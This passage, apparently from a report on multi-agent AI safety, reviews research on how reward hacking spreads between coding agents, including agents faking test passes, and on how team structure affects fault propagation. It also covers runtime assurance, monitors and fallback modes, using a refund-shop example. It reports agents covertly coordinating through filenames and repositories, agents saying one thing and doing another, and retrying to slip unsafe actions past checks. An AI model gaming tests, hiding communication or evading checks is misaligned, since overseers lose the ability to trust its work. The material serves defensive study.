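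The shop could measure the two correlations separately. It could ask each agent whether the documents are genuine in several hundred old claims that clerks have carefully decided. It could then have the agents decide the same claims in their usual working conditions, where paying closes the case. If agents often judge the documents correctly but still pay the same invalid claims, they probably share a preference or a misunderstanding of the policy. Asking them to state the policy would help distinguish the two.

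Even this test assumes that agents behave the same way when the stakes are higher. A model's ignorance of a fact doesn't depend on what other agents do, but agents with compatible aims might coordinate when they have something to gain. Their votes could look independent on ordinary claims but match on the few that matter most.

One of the votes therefore shouldn't come from a language model. For example, ordinary software could block any refund on an order the shop has already refunded. That software can't acquire a preference for closing cases, but it should check the bank's records rather than the case file.

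## How misbehaviour spreads between agents, and how team structure changes it

Agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes without communicating. Agents that read one another's work can also pick up behaviour they would rarely show alone, so a fault in one agent can spread to the whole team.

### What one accepted cheat does to a team

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how cheating spreads between agents, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by several tests, one of which was faulty. For example, the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. Agents could honestly submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report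 the faulty test. They cheated if they added code to give the wrong answer that the test expected.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 agents and let them read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Ninety-four percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

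Seeing the cheat doesn't explain the whole rise from 7 to 94 percent. The team instructions also included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and a third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. When Vaid gave lone agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Another experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rate rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted one.

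### Why catching the cheat isn't enough

Vaid also had an AI reviewer read each submission and decide whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too.

Vaid offers two explanations for copying. The first is that agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission. They often gave it as their reason, and copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record noted that a later audit had overturned the decision. The second is that a cheat shows agents how to pass the test. Every honest program fails the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat may be the only passing code an agent has seen. Agents can still see that code after a rejection has removed the permission.

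Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a separate experiment, 20 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted. The warning's location also mattered, as a note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

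To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. The cheating didn't spread on the other problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

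Agents could also carry the habit into their next task. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 percent against 32.

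These experiments have several limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they give little evidence of how often one would arise in a working company. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about 80 percent of the agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model. Every task was a programming problem on which honest work was bound to look like failure. Even with no cheat to copy, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Copying may be much rarer on tasks where honest work can succeed.

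### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out how the difficulty of a task affects the spread. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small share *x* of all such submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent reads one cheat is then about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent who has read one produces a successful cheat itself, and *u* the chance that an agent who has read none solves the task honestly. Among the next round's passing submissions, the share of cheats will be about *kx*θ/*u*, so from one round to the next it is multiplied by

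*R* = *k*θ / *u*

A small amount of cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose agents read five submissions each and copy a cheat 10 percent of the time. If they can solve 80 percent of the tasks honestly, *R* is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If the tasks are harder and they can solve only 30 percent, *R* is about 1.7. Cheating then spreads because there is less honest work to dilute it, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

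Hu and colleagues trained small open models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat, for instance by adding a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass. They then showed the cheats to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 used the same trick in 52 percent of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85 percent after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1 percent of its first attempts. But when a first attempt failed and it received the error report, it cheated in 14 percent of cases with three examples and 25 percent with ten.

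In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied the cheating and the Claude model didn't. The two groups of experiments used different versions of the models and different cheats, so neither shows that a particular model is immune.

Cheating also spread when agents passed on no code. When a cheating model wrote only the plan, coding agents based on Llama 3.3 70B cheated on up to 41 percent of problems, compared with none when the planner was honest. On hard tasks, the cheat could persist after the original cheater had left. In one chain of agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working from the previous agent's code, it then became more common, and the justifications for it in the code comments grew more persuasive.

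A cheating agent can gain influence even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had language models assign each task to one of four coding agents, based partly on how often each agent had passed the tests. Several of the models chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent. In the refund shop, a managing agent that sent claims to whichever agent closed the most cases would send more of them to the payment agent with the bad preference.

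### Chains, hubs and open discussion

A team's structure determines whose work each agent sees, which affects what it copies. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence, though it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long since surpassed. The study made one agent in each team faulty and compared three structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical team, an agent at the top directs or judges the others, who may also talk among themselves.

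Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 percent in flat ones and 23.7 percent in linear ones, averaged over programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can discard a bad one. The next agent in a linear team usually sees only one answer.

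A hierarchy is more vulnerable to faults near the top. In two of the systems Huang and colleagues tested, a faulty agent that assigned work did more damage than one that carried it out. They also tried to repair the weaker structures by encouraging every agent to challenge what it received and by adding an inspector that corrected messages in transit. Together, these changes recovered up to 96 percent of the lost performance.

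Only two systems represented each structure, and they differed in other ways, so structure may not explain the whole gap. The faults were mistakes the researchers had introduced, such as wrong lines of code, whereas an agent with the wrong values might argue for its mistakes or repeat them after a correction.

Experiments in 2026 confirmed that errors spread easily through chains of agents. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether patients would return to hospital. They replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and least in teams where most or all agents read one another's answers. In teams where one central agent connected the others, corrupting that agent changed more decisions than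 corrupting one at the edge. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that errors accumulated steadily along a chain but grew less in teams with a central agent or many links.

More links also help when agents fail at random. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) made agents give random answers at varying rates, and teams with more agents and more links generally held up better. Random answers rarely agree with one another, so the correct answer is easier to identify.

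But links carry persuasive errors as well as corrections. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrowed a model from the study of epidemics to describe this. If β is the chance that a message converts its reader and δ is the chance that a converted agent drops the error in the next round, an error that starts small will grow when

β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how much messages can multiply as they circulate (it is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom). In a team of nine, ρ is 8 if everyone reads everyone, about 2.8 if one central agent exchanges messages with the other eight, and 0 in a one-way chain, where nothing ever comes back round. By this measure a chain is the safest structure, the opposite of what the other experiments found.

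Xie and colleagues fitted a model to their own experiments, and the fitted values help explain the conflict. The probability that an agent adopted the error after reading a message was 0.92 in a chain but only 0.37 in a decentralised team. An agent with a single source tends to believe it, while one that hears from many colleagues can compare their messages. The error still eventually reached 98 percent of agents in the decentralised team, because they almost never dropped it after adopting it.

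Whether extra links help therefore seems to depend on what the other agents can contribute. In the experiments by Chataigner and colleagues, every agent had the full details of each case and could form its own view. In Vaid's networks, each extra neighbour was another possible source of a working cheat, and honest neighbours had nothing to offer that passed. An intermediate number of links may be best. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still spreading useful information.

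The refund team is a chain that ends with the payment agent, so no other agent sees its decision before the money goes out. The shop could have a separate checker read the original message and the bank's records, so that the check doesn't depend on what the payment agent wrote.

### When safety is nobody's job

A team of agents can behave worse than its members do individually, even if no member is faulty and none copies another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

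In the main task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but an untreated patient with sepsis would die. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the software chose to treat.

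Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same model, in which a manager split the job between eight coders. On one task, the team's safety score with Claude Mythos Preview was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how well the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on a different task.

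The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help in an emergency. Each coder finished its own part, and often nobody checked what the complete program did to patients. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model search every transcript for three events: an agent running the whole program on real data, an agent noticing that the program missed sepsis patients, and an agent trying to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams.

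They then tested how much of the gap these events could explain. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence but isn't proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them. On the news recommender, the same three events explained 16 percent of the gap, which could have been chance.

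Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by having dedicated reviewers, other coders or the manager approve each coder's part. None of these arrangements worked reliably, even when they asked the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. One likely reason is that a reviewer who approves one part at a time still isn't responsible for the finished program. A group chat, which lets agents raise concerns but doesn't decide who must act on them, recovered most of the gap with Mythos Preview, less than half of it with Opus 4.7 and none with Opus 4.6.

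Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. Naming one of them as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better, though the benefit varied by model. The most reliable remedy was to name a lead and also have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This combination brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task with all five models, and close to that level on the news recommender with four of them.

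The two measures seem to work differently. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 76 percent of the improvement from a safety lead but only 6 percent of that from the document. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own part.

The experiments tested only Claude models. The safety score also doesn't penalise excessive caution, so software that treated every patient would score 100 percent while costing four times the budget. "Safer" here therefore means closer to the balance between caution and cost that a single agent would choose, which may not be the right one.

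### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

Everyone in the sepsis team had the same goal. But in many offices, each person will have their own agent, and these agents will compete for the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

Teams of agents generally did worse than a coordinator. When researchers' agents shared a limited budget for running AI jobs, a coordinator based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could send messages and 7 percent if they couldn't. When agents ordered food or booked trips for a group, the coordinator honoured one member's special request about twice as often as a team did.

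Agents in larger teams often did nothing. As the group sharing the budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 4 and 7 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did this.

Teams sometimes failed even when one agent had the information it needed. At a fully booked clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, whose details sometimes arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book patients whose details arrived this way, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80 percent of them. Opus 5 teams did better at the clinic without direct messages, succeeding 81 percent of the time, versus 70 percent with them, perhaps because they could still share facts through the patients' notes.

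The remedy depended on the setting. On the shared budget, groups of 4 and 8 outscored the coordinator when they had a team lead told to put the most valuable work first, but groups of 16 did not. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for its coordinator.

Putting a lead in charge of checkout barely helped with group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and let only a lead check out, 47 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without changes. The agents had usually sent the special request, but the agent placing the order often hadn't received it yet. Blocking checkout until that agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73 percent.

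These failures are mostly due to poor coordination rather than bad values. The experiments didn't test a misaligned coordinator, which would affect every user at once, with no other agent to object. When users' interests conflict, as they do between a shop and its customers, someone also has to decide which of them the coordinator represents.

### Clean records, fresh agents and a responsible lead

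The results suggest hiding rejected work from other agents, because agents copied rejected cheats and rarely cheated when they had neither a cheat to copy nor the sentence about acceptance. Nobody has tested this directly, and Vaid names it as a question for future research. The shop would still need the rejected decisions as evidence, so it could move them to a log that only staff can read. Agents would lose the chance to learn from past mistakes, but staff could state the lesson as a rule without showing the example.

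Vaid also recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A refund has no hidden test, but the shop could keep decisions out of the agents' precedents until a clerk has checked them. Both this suggestion and the idea that a wrong refund in the case file would encourage agents to copy it are inferences from coding experiments.

Vaid's results with fresh agents directly support starting a replacement with a clean context, but those agents had an empty team record as well as a new conversation. A new agent that reads an old record is in the same position as the teammates who saw an accepted cheat, which is another reason to clean the case file first. A suspended agent's answers may also still reach the team. In *Taming "Zombie" Agents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put unreliable agents on standby so that they can return later, and the team continues to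 receive summaries of those agents' earlier answers.

Agents may also communicate outside the official record. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents used filenames as a hidden message board during the attack on Hugging Face, and how separate instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated between test runs through public code repositories. A designer therefore has to control everything agents can write to and later read.

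Giving one agent responsibility for the whole is the best tested of these measures, at least in teams without misaligned members. It is unknown whether a safety lead would restrain a misaligned colleague. A fault in a lead with authority over everyone's work would also probably do the most damage, judging by what Huang and colleagues saw from faulty agents near the top. The shop could let its lead stop payments and send claims to a clerk without letting it approve refunds or raise the bank's limit. A faulty lead could then delay refunds but not pay out money.

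## Switching to a simpler and safer mode of operation

A fallback mode is a simpler, better understood way of operating that a system switches to when its normal mode can no longer be trusted. For example, when a safety lead stops the payments, customers keep sending claims, and something has to handle them. A fallback mode helps only if the system switches in time and the simpler mode is safer in the circumstances.

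### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, a standard engineering design for switching to a simpler and safer mode of operation. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for choosing which one is in control.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short verified check confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correctly sorted, whatever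 is wrong with the fast program.

This works because checking whether a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. In a vehicle, it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex rule therefore rejects a command from the capable controller if the simple controller might be unable to recover after the vehicle carried it out, and otherwise allows it.

The Boeing 777 airliner applies this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, while its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Engineers also have to prevent faults in the normal software from corrupting the secondary controller or keeping it from running in time.

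### A car approaching a wall

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car heading for a wall. The simple controller does nothing but brake as hard as it can. If the car's speed is *v* and braking reduces it by *a* every second, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that take off 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres.

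Suppose the rule checks a new command every half second, and the car is 54 metres from the wall. If the capable controller commands a constant speed, the car will be 44 metres away at the next check and will need 40 metres to stop, so the rule allows the command. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second, the car will be 43.75 metres away and moving at 21 metres per second. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the rule rejects the command and brakes.

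When the car is 35 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Even with full braking, it would reach the wall at about 7 metres per second. A monitor that switches to the safer mode only after harm is visible therefore switches too late.

The rule also depends on an accurate model of the brakes. On a wet road where they slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If it held its speed with 54 metres left, as the rule allowed, it would crash.

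The unverified controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn, and his F-16 fighter fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### When the safety argument doesn't depend on the agent

If safety depends only on the simple parts, a company can replace the capable part without repeating the safety analysis. That would be useful for AI agents, whose models change every few months. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which this is possible.

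The system must define a set of permitted actions that excludes every unsafe action, including any that would leave the fallback unable to recover. Engineers must certify the fallback in advance. The capable component must be unable to act except through the check, or to get past the check by making claims. A rule that skips the check whenever an agent reports high confidence would violate this last condition.

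Many systems instead check each proposed action separately, which is not enough when an agent can try again. If a check wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of ten unsafe attempts 40 percent of the time, and at least one of fifty 92 percent of the time. An agent can get an unsafe action through this way without any bad intent, just by retrying. In the refund shop, a payment agent that reworded its note after each refusal might eventually get an invalid claim past an AI checker. Rewording wouldn't help against a fixed rule that refunds go only to the original card, because the rule gives the same result every time.

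When the check is a fixed rule, Wan and colleagues proved that the chance of ever breaking a safety requirement is at most the chance that the system misjudges the state of the world at some point plus the chance that the advance safety analysis fails. If each of these is 0.1 percent, the chance of a violation is at most 0.2 percent. This limit holds for any agent, including a hostile one or one that the company swaps in halfway through. A worse agent triggers the fallback more often but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The Simplex architecture is a special case in which the system knows its state exactly and considers one command at a time.

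The proof covers a single check on a single route to action. Most agents have several routes, because they can send emails, edit files and make payments. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that several checks on separate routes would need a new analysis. The guarantee also covers only harms written into the safety requirement.

### Fallback modes for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no built-in way to slow down or stop, but a company can take away some of its powers or give its work to something else.

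| Fallback | In the refund shop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent looks up orders and answers questions but can't pay or edit records | It may mislead customers |
| Drafts for approval | The agent recommends a decision and a clerk sends the money | The clerk may approve without reading |
| Narrower task list | The agent handles only parcels that the courier has confirmed as lost | The remaining tasks may be less simple than they look |
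| Different model | An older model decides claims under tighter limits | Both models may have the same flaw |
| Stopping | Claims wait until staff have investigated | Customers go without money they need |

An agent can move through these modes in sequence. After a first warning, the payment agent might switch to writing drafts for approval. If a clerk then found several bad drafts, the clerk could stop the agent altogether.

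Each mode also has to be safe to enter wherever the agent left off. If the system stops the payment agent after it has marked a claim "paid" but before the money goes out, the customer gets nothing and the records show no problem. The shop's software could let the agent finish a payment it has started, or cancel the payment and undo the "paid" mark together.

The switch has to be outside the agent, because what an agent says about its intentions may not match what it does. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven models four tasks, including deleting a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the patient file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. On a harmless task, some agents found the right answer but repeated the calculation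 until they ran out of turns.

Yu and colleagues propose a supervising layer that compares an agent's words with its actions, tracks its progress and can forcibly end its run. A simulated version, run on recordings of the failures, caught the violations they had seen and raised no false alarms on the harmless task. They haven't tested it on live agents, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

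### Circuit breakers and the rule for switching back

Cloud engineers use a simpler switch when one program depends on another that may fail. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* gives it three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

- **Closed:** requests pass through, and the breaker counts failures. If there are too many within a set time, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker rejects every request immediately, which gives the failing program time to recover. When a timer runs out, it becomes half-open.
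- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few requests through. It closes after a set number of consecutive successes, but a single failure opens it again.

A breaker that tests for recovery too soon can flip back and forth between states. Engineers can make it wait longer after each failed test, and an administrator can open or close it by hand. Rapid switching can also make a robot unstable, even if each of its controllers is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path on the sidewalk. To prevent rapid switching, the robot has to wait a minimum time after switching to its simple controller before it can switch back.

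An ordinary circuit breaker would not have protected the refund shop. With settings that Microsoft (2025) lists, a breaker opens for 5 seconds if at least 100 requests arrive within 30 seconds and 10 percent of them fail. The shop receives a claim about every 86 seconds, so the breaker would never receive enough requests to open. It would also count a wrong refund as a success because the payment went through. Even if the breaker measured failures over a whole day and counted every wrong refund, the payment agent's 5 percent error rate would be below the threshold. The shop would need to count the mistakes that clerks find and set the threshold much lower.

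The rule for switching back is also too lenient for an agent with the wrong values. An agent that still made mistakes on 5 percent of claims would get 20 in a row right 36 percent of the time. The shop would need 59 correct decisions in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate had fallen below 5 percent. Even those would prove little if the agent behaved better when it knew it was being tested.

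Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition such as a person's approval. Unlatched switching suits a temporary fault such as an overloaded server. If the shop suspects that its agent has bad values, the switch should be latched, because time alone won't change those values.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

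A company may use a detector, such as a second AI model that reads each action, to decide when to switch. Suppose it catches 95 percent of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones. How useful it is depends on how common bad actions are:

| Per million actions | 5 percent are bad | Ten are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions caught | 47,500 | 9 or 10 |
| False alarms | 9,500 | About 10,000 |
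| Share of alarms that are genuine | 83 percent | 0.1 percent |

In the second case, staff who spent two minutes on each alarm would need over 330 hours to find nine or ten bad actions. The shop, with 1,000 claims a day, would get about ten false alarms a day and a genuine one every 15 weeks. If every alarm suspended the agent for an hour, the shop would spend about seven hours a day in its fallback mode, nearly always because of a false alarm.

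People soon stop trusting an alarm that goes off unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues report that during development of the F-16's system for avoiding collisions with the ground, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set how late the system should step in.

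If ten actions in a million are bad, at least half the alarms will be genuine only if the detector falsely flags no more than about one good action in 100,000. Alternatively, a second detector could recheck everything the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 100 false alarms would remain, along with nine of the ten bad actions. But two detectors built on similar models are unlikely to make independent errors.

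The response can also match the strength of the evidence. A single alarm might only delay a refund by an hour, which does little harm if the alarm is false. A sudden rise in alarms is much stronger evidence of a problem. If the payment agent began to decide 5 percent of claims wrongly, the shop would get about 57 alarms a day instead of ten, and could switch to the simpler mode without knowing which alarms were genuine. This wouldn't catch an agent that does one very harmful thing in a million actions, so the shop still needs spending caps and other limits that don't depend on detection.

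### Replacing a failing agent

A system can also hand a failing agent's job to a new agent. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) built a system that does this automatically. Each agent has a proxy, a program that handles all its messages to and from other agents. The proxy checks the other agents' work against the requirements of their roles and sends back any work that falls short, with comments. If an agent doesn't answer in time or repeatedly fails the check, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised description of the role.

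MA-Mesh was tested on software development, tool use and science questions while agents crashed at random or words in their instructions and outputs were replaced, deleted or shuffled. On average, its accuracy was 32.5 percentage points higher than that of the earlier method by Huang and colleagues, which relies on challenges and an inspector. When agents crashed while building desktop programs, MA-Mesh's accuracy was 71 percent and the earlier method's was 4 percent. Without crashes, MA-Mesh scored 75 percent and the earlier method scored 68 percent.

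Replacement accounted for much of the benefit. With all the faults combined, MA-Mesh completed about 50 percent of web development tasks. It completed 4 percent without replacement and 18 percent without the checks on other agents' work.

Crashes and scrambled text are easier to recover from than wrong values. A crashed agent misses its deadline, and MA-Mesh identified every such agent. A replacement starts with intact instructions, so it doesn't inherit the fault. But if the fault is in the model, a replacement running on the same model will have it too.

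Lee and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembled misalignment, in which an attacker planted malicious content in agents' instructions or outputs. MA-Mesh beat the earlier method by 45 points, though its proxies identified only 52 to 93 percent of the affected agents, depending on the task and the attack. The harm again came from outside the agent, so replacing the agent could remove it. The experiments also assumed that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail.

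### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023 a vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order to the company, quoted in KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, the department found that the manoeuvre had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

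Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another. It was dangerous here because of where the pedestrian was. A fallback has to be safe in the situations that trigger it, which are often unusual.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

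Some of the stalled Waymo cars blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. Freeing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is hard if a company treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake or fire.

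Waiting for a person is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it fails if the whole fleet needs help at once. The refund shop could have the same problem. A clerk who takes three minutes per claim can decide 160 claims in an eight-hour day, which is enough if the agents pass on 50 a day. If a fault sends all 1,000 daily claims to the clerk, the backlog grows by 840 a day.

Ordinary software has similar failures. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes one at Amazon in about 2001. The company's web servers got delivery times from a local store of recent data, and if that failed, they queried the main database. This worked for months, until the local stores all failed at about the same time and every server queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers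 would only have been unable to see delivery times.

AWS reports that Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks, because they run so rarely that nobody knows whether they work. Amazon prefers to make the normal mode more reliable, and advises using any essential fallback as often as possible. Relying on the normal mode is harder to justify when it is an agent whose values nobody can verify. The shop could still exercise its fallback by having clerks decide some claims every day without the agent's help, and occasionally sending them a full day's claims to find out how quickly the queue grows.

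### Limits that don't require a measure of good values

The braking rule works because engineers can measure speed and distance. The main objection to using Simplex against misalignment is that nobody can measure how close a refund decision is to being unacceptable. Requirements are difficult to specify even for physical machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The open problems it lists include writing the specifications and making sure that a system's simplified picture of the world is accurate.

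A monitor that checks only physical safety can miss faults that make a system fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car a faulty planner that skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden zones or wasted its fuel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no monitor. When a monitor also predicted whether the car could still meet its mission limits, the success rate rose to 73 percent.

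Designers can therefore turn part of a system's purpose into measurable limits. But Tsai and Hariri had an easier case, because the planner's faults broke exactly the rules that their monitor checked. The refund shop can also check that an order exists, that the claim arrived in time and that nobody has already refunded the order, but the payment agent's 50 wrong refunds a day could pass all of these checks.

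Better judgement at the moment of payment may not solve this. Suppose a false claim and a valid one would look identical to the check. If α is the probability that it allows the false claim and β the probability that it blocks the valid one, Wan and colleagues showed that

α + β ≥ 1

If such false claims come with the same evidence as valid ones, a check that lets through at most 1 percent of the false claims must block at least 99 percent of the valid ones. If the evidence differs somewhat, the share of false claims let through and the share of valid claims blocked must add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ runs from 0 for identical evidence to 1 for evidence that always tells the two apart. With δ at 0.3, a check that lets through at most 1 percent of the false claims must still block at least 69 percent of the valid ones.

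The shop can avoid this choice by taking an action acceptable in either case, such as asking the customer to return the item before it pays. It can also pass the claim to a clerk, who might call the courier and get evidence that the check didn't have.

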